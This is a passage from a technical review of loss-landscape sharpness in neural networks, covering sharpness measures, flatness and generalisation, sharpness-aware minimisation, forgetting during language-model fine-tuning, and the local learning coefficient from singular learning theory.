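A small model suggests why no single measure may work everywhere. In a diagonal linear network, the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs with coefficients $\beta_i = u_iv_i$. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the network fits the data perfectly, then with a suitable scaling of the perturbations, average-case sharpness equals $\sum_i|\beta_i|$ and worst-case sharpness equals $\max_i|\beta_i|$. A network with coefficients $(1,0,0,0)$ therefore has lower average-case sharpness than one with $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$ (1 against 2), but higher worst-case sharpness (1 against 0.5). The average-case measure favours the better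 kind of solution if only a few inputs matter in the real problem, and the worst-case measure does if all of them matter equally. Both measures are invariant to rescaling, so invariance cannot be used to choose between them.

Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such networks on a problem in which 90% of the true coefficients were zero. The suitable measure had a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss. Nobody knows how to choose a suitable measure for a vision transformer on ImageNet.

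### Language models with the same loss

Language models have hardly any generalisation gap for sharpness to predict after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining repeats little of its data, so the loss on new text from the same source is close to the training loss. Sharpness might still predict how well the model does on other tasks, how easily it learns from fine-tuning, and how much it forgets during fine-tuning.

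In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), Liu, Xie and colleagues studied the first of these possibilities with models of up to 730 million parameters. The models learned to fill in hidden words in artificial text. Because the researchers knew the text's exact probabilities, they could tell when a model had reached the lowest possible loss, and compare models that were equally good at the pretraining task.

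One 235-million-parameter transformer was trained normally, and another was trained with an extra objective designed to damage its performance on later tasks. Both had a pretraining loss of 3.20. The normal model had a Hessian trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7% on a classification task, and the damaged one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Less artificial comparisons also linked a lower trace to higher accuracy. Among models of different sizes with almost the same loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as size increased, while accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. When training continued after the loss had stopped improving, the trace kept falling and accuracy rose by 1.6 points on one dataset and 4.0 on another.

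The proposed cause is gradient noise. Even a model that gives the correct probabilities cannot predict every next word with certainty, so each batch still changes its parameters. Liu and colleagues show that at the lowest possible loss, the covariance of this noise equals the Hessian. They also prove that SGD with a small learning rate drifts along a connected set of equally good minima towards a lower Hessian trace. The proof does not cover AdamW, the variant of Adam used in their experiments. For a tiny transformer that completes sequences of brackets, they prove that the flattest solution counts brackets in a way that transfers to a new task, whereas sharper solutions can fit the same data with random features. Real language models rarely get near the lowest possible loss, so it is uncertain how far these results extend to them.

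### The cost of measuring curvature

Computing the largest eigenvalue or the trace requires Hessian-vector products, which involve differentiating the gradient. Kalra and colleagues point out that the fast attention code used to train large models typically cannot do this. An eigenvalue solver may also need hundreds of products and still fail to converge. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Yano, Kiyono and colleagues nevertheless estimated the trace for models with 1 billion parameters.

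Two methods need less computation because they use only forward passes, in which the model computes its outputs without any derivatives. One, used in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026), adds Gaussian noise to the weights and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after. For noise with a small standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is about $\sigma^2\operatorname{tr}(G)/2$, where $G$ is the Fisher information matrix. The divergence matches the average rise in loss only if the model's probabilities are correct, as in Liu and colleagues' result, so it could be misleading for a model that is confidently wrong. Rofin and colleagues checked the method against true sharpness on a model with 14 million parameters, several hundred times smaller than the largest they studied.

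Kalra and colleagues propose an alternative, critical sharpness, defined as $2/\eta_c$, where $\eta_c$ is the smallest learning rate at which the next training step would raise the loss. To find $\eta_c$, they double or halve the learning rate until the loss after the step crosses the current loss, then narrow the interval. The search usually takes five or six forward passes.

The drawback is that critical sharpness depends on the direction of the step. For the valley-shaped loss $0.1x_1^2+2x_2^2$, the largest eigenvalue is 4 everywhere. At the point $(1,1)$, the gradient points almost directly across the valley, and critical sharpness is 3.99. At $(10, 0.1)$, the gradient points mostly along the valley floor, and critical sharpness is 0.35. In small networks trained on the full dataset at every step, Kalra and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue rose steadily from early on, while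 critical sharpness stayed nearly constant and then jumped.

| Measure | Largest model | Computation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | About 10 million parameters in most studies | Up to hundreds of Hessian-vector products | Curvature in all other directions |
| Trace (Yano and colleagues) | 1 billion | Hessian-vector products with random vectors | Whether a few directions or many are steep |
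| Change in predictions under noise (Rofin and colleagues) | 8 billion | Forward passes | Single steep directions, and errors in the model's probabilities |
| Critical sharpness (Kalra and colleagues) | 7 billion | Five or six forward passes, once the step is known | Curvature away from the next step |

The adaptive worst-case measure takes an intermediate amount of compute. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that about 20 gradient steps were usually enough to find a perturbation that raises the loss substantially.

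### Sharpness during pretraining

*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that models with 170 million parameters have extremely high sharpness at the start of training, which makes training unstable at a high learning rate without a gradual warm-up. In OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, Kalra and colleagues found that critical sharpness dropped quickly at first, then rose through the rest of the 4 trillion tokens of pretraining while the learning rate fell.

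To separate the effect of the learning rate from that of more training, Rofin and colleagues looked at SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, whose learning rates stay constant for most of pretraining and fall only at the end. In both models, sharpness stayed level during the constant phase and rose steeply once the learning rate began to fall. They note that this evidence is correlational, because they did not train the models themselves.

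Yano and colleagues trained their own models. Among those with 1 billion parameters, the models whose learning rate decayed ended with a Hessian trace about two to three times that of the model whose learning rate stayed constant.

### Forgetting and fine-tuning

A sharper model might forget more when fine-tuning moves its weights. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was a better base model than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but after fine-tuning it scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following benchmark and about 2% lower on several general benchmarks. They saw no such decline in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens.

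These checkpoints also differed in their learning rate, so Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, decaying the learning rate to zero in each run. The same amount of noise in the weights did more damage the longer a model had trained. With enough noise, performance first improved with more pretraining and then got worse. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. Rofin and colleagues attribute the problem to learning-rate decay, and forgetting in SmolLM3 did jump when the decay began. But decay cannot be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues' small models all had the same decay and the longer-trained ones were still more fragile.

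Yano and colleagues tested the practical implication by leaving out the learning-rate decay. The constant-rate model had a higher pretraining loss than the best decayed model of the same size, by 0.071 with 1 billion parameters and 0.127 with 8 billion. After fine-tuning, its average score across three benchmarks was higher, by 0.3 points with 1 billion parameters and 1.1 with 8 billion. Across the 1-billion-parameter models, the correlation between the trace and the score after fine-tuning was −0.709. However, there were only seven of these models, one for each learning-rate schedule, and a correlation that strong would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Their scores also differed by at most 1.2 points.

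Curvature should matter most in the direction that fine-tuning actually takes. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta$, the second-order approximation at a minimum gives

$$L(\theta+\Delta)-L(\theta) \approx \tfrac12\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\Delta^\top H\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2},$$

where $L$ is the pretraining loss. The rescaling objection has less force here than it does for generalisation. Rescaling leaves the function alone, but it changes what an optimiser's next steps do to that function, so a rescaled model may really forget more.

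*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this approximation on models with 60 million parameters. It usually predicted more forgetting than occurred, and the overestimate grew with longer pretraining and higher fine-tuning learning rates. Directional curvature is therefore more a rough upper limit on forgetting than an accurate forecast. Models pretrained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the loss under the worst small change to the weights, had less curvature in the fine-tuning direction and forgot less. After fine-tuning on computer code, their pretraining loss rose by about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for ordinary models that had learned the code equally well. The advantage remained when both kinds of model started from the same pretraining loss, so slower training under SAM does not explain it.

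SAM roughly doubles the computation per step, so Watts and colleagues used it on the larger OLMo-2 1B only in a final training stage of 50 billion tokens. The resulting model scored 42.9 before fine-tuning, slightly below the standard model's 43.2. It then lost 31% and 22% less performance than the standard model when fine-tuned on two mathematics datasets, 35% less when fine-tuned on general instructions, and 40% less when its weights were stored with only 4 bits each. SAM showed no benefit when the model was fine-tuned on music data. Watts and colleagues measured the Hessian only in the 60-million-parameter models, so they did not confirm that lower curvature was responsible for the gains at the larger size.

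The learning rate has opposite effects during pretraining and fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues found that in four models with about 1 billion parameters, a lower fine-tuning rate preserved more of the original abilities at the same fine-tuning loss. This fits the CLIP results, where gentle fine-tuning left models sharper but better on shifted images. Low sharpness before fine-tuning may help a model retain its original abilities, but low sharpness afterwards can be a sign that fine-tuning has overwritten some of them.

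Kalra and colleagues used curvature to choose training data. They computed a training step for OLMo-2 7B from a mixture of mathematics and general pretraining text, then measured how large that step could be before it raised the loss on various tasks. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the pretraining loss was about ten times as sharp in that direction as the other losses. A mixture with about 70% pretraining text allowed the largest step without harming any of the tasks. In training runs of 1 billion tokens, about 60% pretraining text gave the best balance between a mathematics benchmark and a general-knowledge one. The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one pair of benchmarks.

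## Whether flatness causes generalisation

A measure can predict generalisation without causing it, for instance if the learning rate affects both. To test whether flatness is a cause, an experimenter has to change it and see whether test error changes too. Rescaling the layers changes plain sharpness but not test error, so flatness can affect test error only by influencing which function training finds.

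Even that weaker idea contains several claims. One is that flatness is sufficient for generalisation, meaning that every flat network that fits its training data does well on new data. Another is that flatness is necessary, meaning that every network that does well on new data is flat. A third is that training methods designed to find flat minima work because the minima are flat. Any of these could be true while the others are false. A recent review, Huang and Deng (2026), *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, still calls the relationship between flatness and generalisation "subtle".

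### Flat networks that fail

Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, tested whether flatness is sufficient in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all 1 or −1 at random, and the label is the product of the first two. A network that generalises must discover that the other $d-2$ numbers are irrelevant. The loss is the squared error and the sharpness measure is the Hessian trace. When a network fits all $n$ training examples exactly, the trace has a simple form:

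$$\operatorname{tr}(H) = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\rVert^2 .$$

The trace then depends only on how sensitive the output $f$ is to the parameters at each training example. Wen and colleagues compared four versions of the hidden layer, training each with SAM on one example at a time, which theory links to a low Hessian trace.

| Hidden layer | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
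|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and simplified batch normalisation | Yes, if the training set is varied enough | Yes |
| Bias | No | No |
| Bias and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum of inputs. Without one, a neuron with weights $w$ is active when $w\cdot x > 0$, which is true for at least a quarter of all possible inputs. At most half of the inputs can give exactly zero, because changing the sign of one input number with a non-zero weight changes $w\cdot x$. The rest divide equally between positive and negative, since $-x$ gives the opposite sign to $x$. With enough training examples, every neuron is therefore active on many of them and adds to the trace on each one. A low trace then keeps the weights small overall, which limits how complex the function can be. Wen and colleagues prove that about $d\log d$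 examples are enough for the error bound on the flattest solutions to become useful, and that the bound shrinks roughly as $d/n$. A kernel method based on the same kind of network needs about $d^2$ examples.

Adding a bias removes this protection. Each input is a corner of a cube, so a neuron with a suitable bias can be active at one training example and nowhere else on the cube. A network with one such neuron per example fits the training data perfectly and outputs zero for every other input. With $d=30$ and $n=100$, it is correct on fewer than one in ten million possible inputs.

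This memorising network is also as flat as possible. If an example activates one neuron with strength $h$, and the neuron's outgoing weight is $a$, then $ah$ must equal the example's label, which is 1 or −1. The squared gradient at the example is $a^2(d+1)+h^2$, which is smallest when $h^2=\sqrt{d+1}$, and no other arrangement of neurons can give a lower value. A second network uses only four neurons, each active for one combination of the first two input numbers, and classifies every input correctly. It has exactly the same trace, because each training example again activates one neuron with the same strength, and the trace does not depend on how many examples share a neuron.

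In experiments with these values of $d$ and $n$, SAM reached a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse, and its test performance declined further after 4,000 epochs. The memorising construction also works for deeper networks with biases if each training input is a vertex of the inputs' convex hull, which holds when all inputs have the same length.

Wen and colleagues used a simplified form of layer normalisation that divides the hidden activations by their overall length. The flattest solutions again include both a memorising network and a correct one, yet SAM generalised almost perfectly. Since the two solutions are equally flat, something other than the trace must have led SAM to the correct one, and nobody has identified what it was. The networks are tiny and the task is artificial, but one counterexample is enough to refute the general claim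 that flatness is sufficient for generalisation.

### Confident networks under logistic loss

Classifiers are usually trained with logistic loss or its multiclass version, cross-entropy. With these losses, an overfitted network can also become flat by producing large outputs. For a label $y$ of 1 or −1 and an output $f$, the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-yf})$. Its second derivative with respect to the output is 0.25 at $f=0$ but only about 0.000045 at $f=10$. Under squared error, the second derivative is the same for every output.

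Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, studied networks whose input is a single number. They took $n$ equally spaced inputs with any labels at all, including random ones, and constructed a network whose output has size $\gamma$ and the right sign at each input. The largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most a constant times

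$$(n^2\gamma+1)\,e^{-\gamma}.$$

With 100 inputs, this expression is about 4.5 for $\gamma=10$ and about $3\times10^{-8}$ for $\gamma=30$. The network's outputs become more sensitive to its parameters as $\gamma$ grows, but the curvature of the loss shrinks much faster. An overfitted network can therefore become arbitrarily flat by growing more confident.

According to Qiao and Wang, this cannot happen with squared loss in the same setting, where every network that fits noisy labels exactly is sharp. Their result is compatible with the memorising networks described above, which also use squared loss, because on a line only the leftmost and rightmost inputs are corners, so no single neuron can isolate an example in the middle.

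Flatness still helps in part of the input range. Qiao and Wang call an input uncertain if the size of the network's output there is below a chosen threshold. Between the outermost uncertain inputs, a low top eigenvalue limits how much the function can bend, although the limit weakens towards the edges. The result does not restrict a network that is confident everywhere, because such a network has no uncertain inputs. To exclude these networks, Qiao and Wang assume that the expected loss on new data approaches the best possible value as $n$ grows, however slowly, so the theorem assumes some generalisation from the start. They also assume that the outputs are bounded and that the network fits the training labels in the region at least as well as the true function does. Under these assumptions, flatness improves the rate at which the remaining error shrinks in this region to about $n^{-2/5}$,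 which is nearly optimal.

In their experiments, gradient descent with a constant learning rate did not end at the flat, overfitted solutions, especially with larger training sets. Learning rates of 0.8 or 1 produced simpler functions than a rate of 0.01. Training may therefore avoid these solutions in practice, but because they are flat, something other than flatness must explain why.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

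SAM is the most direct attempt to use flatness to improve a network. Each step in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* first moves uphill by a distance $\rho$ and computes the gradient there, then applies that gradient to the original parameters:

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

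In the two-parameter model with prediction $uvx$, gradient descent with very small steps keeps $u^2-v^2$ constant, whereas a small SAM step near the curve of minima multiplies it by about $1-2\eta\rho^2$. Repeated SAM steps therefore lead to $u=v=1$, the minimum with the lowest Hessian trace. This flattening does not change test error, because every point on the curve gives the same function.

SAM does lower test error in real networks. *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (Müller, Rolnick and colleagues, 2023) compares SAM with ordinary training and with a version of SAM that perturbs only the normalisation layers, whose learned scales and shifts typically make up about 0.1% of the parameters. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

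| Network and data | Ordinary training | SAM | SAM on normalisation layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 72.82 | 75.07 | 75.58 |
| ResNeXt, CIFAR-100 | 80.16 | 81.79 | 82.22 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 80.71 | 83.11 | 84.19 |
| Small vision transformer, ImageNet | 68.20 | 71.90 | 72.64 |

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, SAM's gain was smaller, from 77.03% to 77.65%. With stronger data augmentation, ordinary SAM was slightly better than the restricted version for ResNet-56.

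Müller and colleagues measured the worst-case adaptive sharpness of the WideResNets, with normalised outputs. At one radius it was 0.201 after ordinary training, 0.139 after SAM and 0.296 after SAM on the normalisation layers alone. The networks trained with SAM on the normalisation layers alone were the most accurate, yet they were also the sharpest, both by this measure and by most of the others tried. Perturbing the same number of randomly chosen parameters gave only 80.97% accuracy, so the benefit does not come simply from perturbing fewer parameters.

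A variant of SAM improved accuracy more than ordinary SAM did while making the network sharper, so reducing this kind of sharpness cannot fully explain the gains. Flatness might still account for part of ordinary SAM's gain. Müller and colleagues found that both versions reduced the rank of the network's internal features, roughly the number of independent directions they use, from 4,004 to 3,798 and 3,728. They did not test whether this reduction improves accuracy.

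Making SAM's perturbations larger can also lead to flatter minima with lower accuracy. In *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Deng and Pang (2026) derived an upper limit on the largest Hessian eigenvalue at minima where SAM can settle. With the other settings fixed, doubling the perturbation radius $\rho$ lowers this limit by about 21%. Across 900 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a larger radius consistently went with a smaller top eigenvalue, but accuracy could fall when the radius became too large. This drop may not count against flatness, because a large radius could disrupt training in other ways. Deng and Pang attribute the drop to perturbations that reach beyond the region where SAM's approximation holds.

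### Forcing networks to be sharp

If flatness is necessary for generalisation, networks that are prevented from becoming flat should fail to generalise. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) tested this using relative flatness, which combines a layer's curvature with the size of its weights and is low for flat networks.

The first experiment used grokking, because it separates fitting the training data from generalising. A two-layer transformer learned modular arithmetic over a million steps. Its relative flatness value stayed high while it memorised the training set and dropped sharply when it began to generalise. A rival measure was based on neural collapse, a state in which the internal features of all the examples in a class gather around a single point. This measure began to fall earlier, during memorisation.

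Timing alone cannot identify the cause, so Han and colleagues also intervened. They tested neural collapse by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that prevented the clustering without affecting its accuracy. They tested flatness by training networks with a reward for a high relative flatness value, which pushed them towards sharp solutions.

| Network and data | Validation accuracy, normal training | Validation accuracy, sharpness rewarded throughout | Relative flatness value before and after removing the reward |
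|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | About 78% | About 60% | 2,210 → 1.91 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-100 | About 43% | About 38% | 22,213 → 313 |

In separate runs, they removed the reward part-way through training and applied standard regularisation. Accuracy then rose to its normal level, much as it does in grokking. They report similar behaviour in two small language models fine-tuned to classify sentiment.

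This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but the reward changes more than sharpness. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the reward conflicts with the cross-entropy loss, because the reward works only while predictions are uncertain and cross-entropy pushes them towards certainty. This conflict may have made the networks learn worse features. Han and colleagues also used a closed-form upper bound in place of exact relative flatness. Opazo later made a bound of this kind about 100 times higher without changing any predictions, and grokking happened at the same step as before. Generalisation therefore does not require a low value of the bound, though it might still require a low value of exact relative flatness.

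The accuracies also fit poorly with the word "necessary". A network that classifies 60% of new images correctly when guessing would give 10% has generalised considerably, and so has one that reaches 38% on 100 classes. At most, these networks needed flatness to reach their best accuracy. Han and colleagues call relative flatness "potentially necessary" in their abstract, which fits the evidence better than their title. They also note that training networks to be flatter than usual does not improve generalisation much.

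The theoretical counterexamples are flat networks that generalise poorly, so they do not refute the claim that flatness is necessary for generalisation. Dinh and colleagues' rescaled networks, which are sharp but generalise well, do refute it when flatness is measured by plain sharpness, but most rescaling leaves relative flatness unchanged. Müller and colleagues showed that a sharper network can generalise better, although they did not measure relative flatness and their networks were only moderately sharper than usual.

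Han and colleagues do not argue that flatness is sufficient for generalisation. The theory behind relative flatness also requires the training features to represent those of new data. The memorising networks with a bias fail this requirement completely, because each training example has its own neuron and a new input activates none of these neurons. Han and colleagues also prove that full neural collapse on the training data drives relative flatness towards zero as the last layer's weights grow. The proof does not require the labels to be correct, so a network that has memorised wrong labels could become flat in the same way, as under logistic loss.

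### When noise leads to sharper solutions

Keskar and colleagues proposed that noise in small-batch training pushes networks towards flat minima. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) solves a model in which this noise can push networks towards sharp minima instead. The network multiplies the input by several weight matrices, with no activation function in between, and learns a linear rule from noisy labels. Many combinations of matrices have the same product, so the minima range from flat to arbitrarily sharp.

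Earlier theory holds that SGD with a small learning rate approximately minimises the loss plus a penalty on the size of the batch gradients. Among equally good minima, it therefore settles where the gradients fluctuate least. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of output $k$ with respect to the parameters and $s_k^2$ the variance of the noise in its label. At a minimum, if the noise is independent across outputs,

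$$\operatorname{tr}(H) = \sum_k \mathbb{E}\lVert g_k\rVert^2, \qquad \text{fluctuation} = \sum_k s_k^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert g_k\rVert^2 .$$

If every output has the same noise, the two sums are proportional and SGD converges to the flattest minimum. If one output has much less noise than another, large gradients for that output add little to the fluctuation but just as much to the trace, so SGD converges to a sharper solution. In the simplest case, with two layers and two outputs, the lowest possible trace is 8. When one label's noise has 10 times the standard deviation of the other's, Xu and colleagues' formula gives a trace of 18.7, and at 100 times it gives about 146.

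When Xu and colleagues switched during training to gradient descent on the full dataset, which has no batch noise, the sharpening stopped. They also found that more uneven label noise led to sharper solutions in small non-linear networks, recurrent networks and transformers. They suggest that this could explain why language models sharpen, because words such as "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs. This explanation may not hold at the lowest possible pretraining loss. Liu and colleagues showed that the noise covariance equals the Hessian there, so reducing the fluctuation also reduces the trace, however much the words differ in predictability.

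The solution applies to small learning rates and describes sharpness, not test error. All the minima in the model compute the same linear function on the data, so they generalise equally well. Whether SGD reaches a flat or a sharp minimum can therefore depend on the label noise without affecting generalisation.

### Flatness as compressed representations

*A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) proposes that low sharpness mainly indicates that a network responds weakly to small changes in its input. The paper calls this compression, because the network maps nearby inputs to outputs that are even closer together.

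The argument starts at the first layer, which multiplies the input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. A small change in $x$ alters the product $Wx$, and so does a small change in $W$. If the output is insensitive to changes in $W$, it must also be fairly insensitive to changes in $x$. For a network that fits its data exactly under squared loss, Chen and colleagues derive

$$\text{average sensitivity} \le \lVert W\rVert\,\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i \lVert x_i\rVert^{-2}}\;\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(H)},$$

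where sensitivity is the largest rate at which the output can change as the input moves away from a training example. They derive similar bounds for the later layers and for the volume that a small region of inputs occupies after passing through the network.

In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates and smaller batches lowered both the Hessian trace and the sensitivity. Across 181 pretrained vision transformers, models with lower adaptive sharpness tended to have lower sensitivity relative to the size of the input, though two model families were clear exceptions. The correlation disappeared without the adjustments for scale, and relative flatness showed no significant correlation with sensitivity in Chen and colleagues' other experiments. The transformers were trained with cross-entropy, but Chen and colleagues computed their sharpness with squared loss because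 confident networks can look deceptively flat under cross-entropy.

Sharpness consistently correlated more strongly with these compression measures than with the generalisation gap. Insensitivity to input changes helps when new inputs differ from training inputs by something like random noise, but it can hurt when a small difference matters, as when two long documents differ only in the fact that a question asks about. Chen and colleagues also point out that the usual picture of flat minima assumes the test loss is a copy of the training loss shifted sideways. If the two losses differ in some other way, a flat minimum can have a larger generalisation gap than a sharp one.

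Low sharpness does not guarantee compression either, because the bound also depends on the size of the weights. In the memorising networks with a bias, enlarging each neuron's incoming weights and adjusting its bias can make its response around its training example arbitrarily steep. The neuron's activation at that example and the Hessian trace stay the same.

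## The local learning coefficient and what its theory promises

Where the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, curvature does not show how far the parameters can move without raising the loss much. That depends on the first nonzero higher-order term in the loss's Taylor expansion. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures this freedom by how fast the volume of parameters with loss below a threshold shrinks as the threshold is lowered towards the minimum.

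### Singular models

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call a statistical model regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite, and therefore invertible, everywhere. Every other model is singular. In a regular model, the expected loss curves upwards in every direction around the best parameters, and much of classical statistics relies on this.

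Neural networks fail both conditions, and so does the two-parameter model that predicts $uvx$, because of the rescalings that leave the function unchanged. In the AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician, calls such rescalings the boring kind of degeneracy, since a ReLU network has them whatever it has learned. The more interesting kind depends on the solution. Suppose a network with four hidden units learns a function that needs only three. If either the incoming or the outgoing weights of the spare unit are all zero, its other weights can take any value. These two sets of solutions cross where all of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights are zero.

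### Definition and worked values

Take a local minimum $w^*$ of the expected loss $L$ on new data, which the theory calls the population loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the parameters in a small ball around $w^*$ whose loss exceeds $L(w^*)$ by less than $\epsilon$. If $L$ is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, then as $\epsilon$ goes to zero

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1}.$$

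The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. From here on, $\lambda$ means the LLC, not an eigenvalue. A low LLC means the volume shrinks slowly, so a relatively large share of the nearby parameters is almost as good as $w^*$.

| Loss | Where | Hessian | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic bowl in $d$ parameters | Its minimum | Invertible | $d/2$ | 1 |
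| $w^4$ | $w=0$ | Zero | 1/4 | 1 |
| $(uv-1)^2$ | Any point of the valley | One zero eigenvalue | 1/2 | 1 |
| $u^2v^2$ | Origin | Zero | 1/2 | 2 |
| $u^2v^4$ | Origin | Zero | 1/4 | 1 |

For a quadratic bowl with curvatures $h_1,\dots,h_d$, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid with half-widths $\sqrt{2\epsilon/h_i}$. Its volume is a constant times $\epsilon^{d/2}$, so the LLC is $d/2$ and the curvatures affect only the constant $c$. The valley $0.1x_1^2+2x_2^2$ and a round bowl with the same trace both have an LLC of 1.

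For $w^4$, the low-loss region is the interval between $-\epsilon^{1/4}$ and $\epsilon^{1/4}$. Making $\epsilon$ 10,000 times smaller shrinks it only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for $w^2$.

For the loss $(uv-1)^2$, the strip around the curve $uv=1$ where the loss is below $\epsilon$ is about $2\sqrt{\epsilon}/\sqrt{a^2+1/a^2}$ wide at the point $(a,1/a)$. The strip is about seven times narrower at $a=10$ than at $a=1$, but at both points its area inside a small ball is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$. The LLC is therefore 1/2 everywhere on the curve, although the sharpness has no upper bound.

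When the same model has to learn that $y$ is always zero, its loss is $u^2v^2$, up to a constant, and the minima are the two axes. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) uses this loss to introduce the multiplicity. Within the square from −1 to 1, the low-loss area is $2\sqrt\epsilon\,(2+\log 1/\epsilon)$. The exponent of $\epsilon$ is still 1/2, but the multiplicity is 2 because the area gains a logarithm where the axes cross. The losses $u^2v^2$ and $u^2v^4$ have different LLCs at the origin, even though the Hessian there is zero for both.

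The LLC can also be interpreted in terms of the number of bits needed to specify a network. Lau and colleagues calculate that, when $m=1$, halving an already small tolerance $\epsilon$ requires about $\lambda$ extra bits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber counted the bits needed at a fixed tolerance, and the LLC is the rate at which that count grows as the tolerance shrinks.

For more complicated losses, a theorem by Hironaka guarantees coordinates in which the loss is locally a product of even powers, and the LLC can be read off in those coordinates. Finding them for a particular network is hard, but *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives a formula for upper bounds on the LLC. Consider a network with one input, one output, no biases and three hidden units that use swish, a smooth relative of ReLU. This network has six weights, and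 a regular model with six weights would have an LLC of 3. At the points where all the spare weights are zero, the formula gives upper bounds of 1, 1.75 and 2.5 when the true function needs zero, one and two hidden units. The LLC therefore depends on what the network has to learn as well as on its size.

### Invariance

Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC does not change under any smooth, invertible change of parameters. Near a given point, such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it can alter $c$ but not the exponent. The result covers rescaling layers and neurons, and mixing query and key matrices in attention layers. The proof relies on the limit, because the volume at any fixed $\epsilon$ is not invariant.

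Two parameter settings can still compute the same function and have different LLCs if no such change connects them. Suppose a model predicts $uv^2x$ and the correct output is always zero, so its loss is proportional to $u^2v^4$. Every point with $u=0$ or $v=0$ gives the correct function, but the LLC is 1/2 where only $u$ is zero and 1/4 wherever $v$ is zero. The values differ because the LLC depends on the loss around a solution in parameter space, which the function alone does not determine.

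### The free-energy formula

Watanabe's main results concern Bayesian learning, which produces a distribution over parameters rather than a single network. The learner starts with a prior distribution and multiplies the weight of each parameter setting $w$ by the probability it gives the training data. This probability is $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $L_n$ is the average negative log-probability on $n$ training examples. Normalising the weights gives the posterior distribution. The free energy of a region of parameter space is minus the logarithm of its total weight before normalising, so regions with lower free energy have higher posterior probability.

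Around a minimum $w^*$, parameters with an excess loss well above $1/n$ lose nearly all their weight. What remains is roughly the volume $V(1/n)$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. Taking minus the logarithm gives

$$F_n = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{a term that stays bounded}.$$

In a regular model, $\lambda\log n$ equals $\tfrac d2\log n$, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to compare models. Earlier work on flat minima added $\tfrac12\log\det H$ to that penalty. Lau and colleagues point out that this extra term is undefined for neural networks, because $H$ has at least one zero eigenvalue and so its determinant is zero.

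The formula describes a trade-off between fit and complexity that changes with the amount of data. Suppose basin A has a loss of 0.11 and an LLC of 20, and basin B has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 30. Without its smaller terms, the formula gives both basins the same value when $0.01n = 10\log n$, or at about 9,118 examples.

| Examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
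| 1,000 | 248.2 | 307.2 | Overwhelmingly A |
| 8,000 | 1,059.7 | 1,069.6 | A by about 19,000 to 1 |
| 9,118 | 1,185.3 | 1,185.3 | Even |
| 10,000 | 1,284.2 | 1,276.3 | B by about 2,700 to 1 |
| 20,000 | 2,398.1 | 2,297.1 | Overwhelmingly B |

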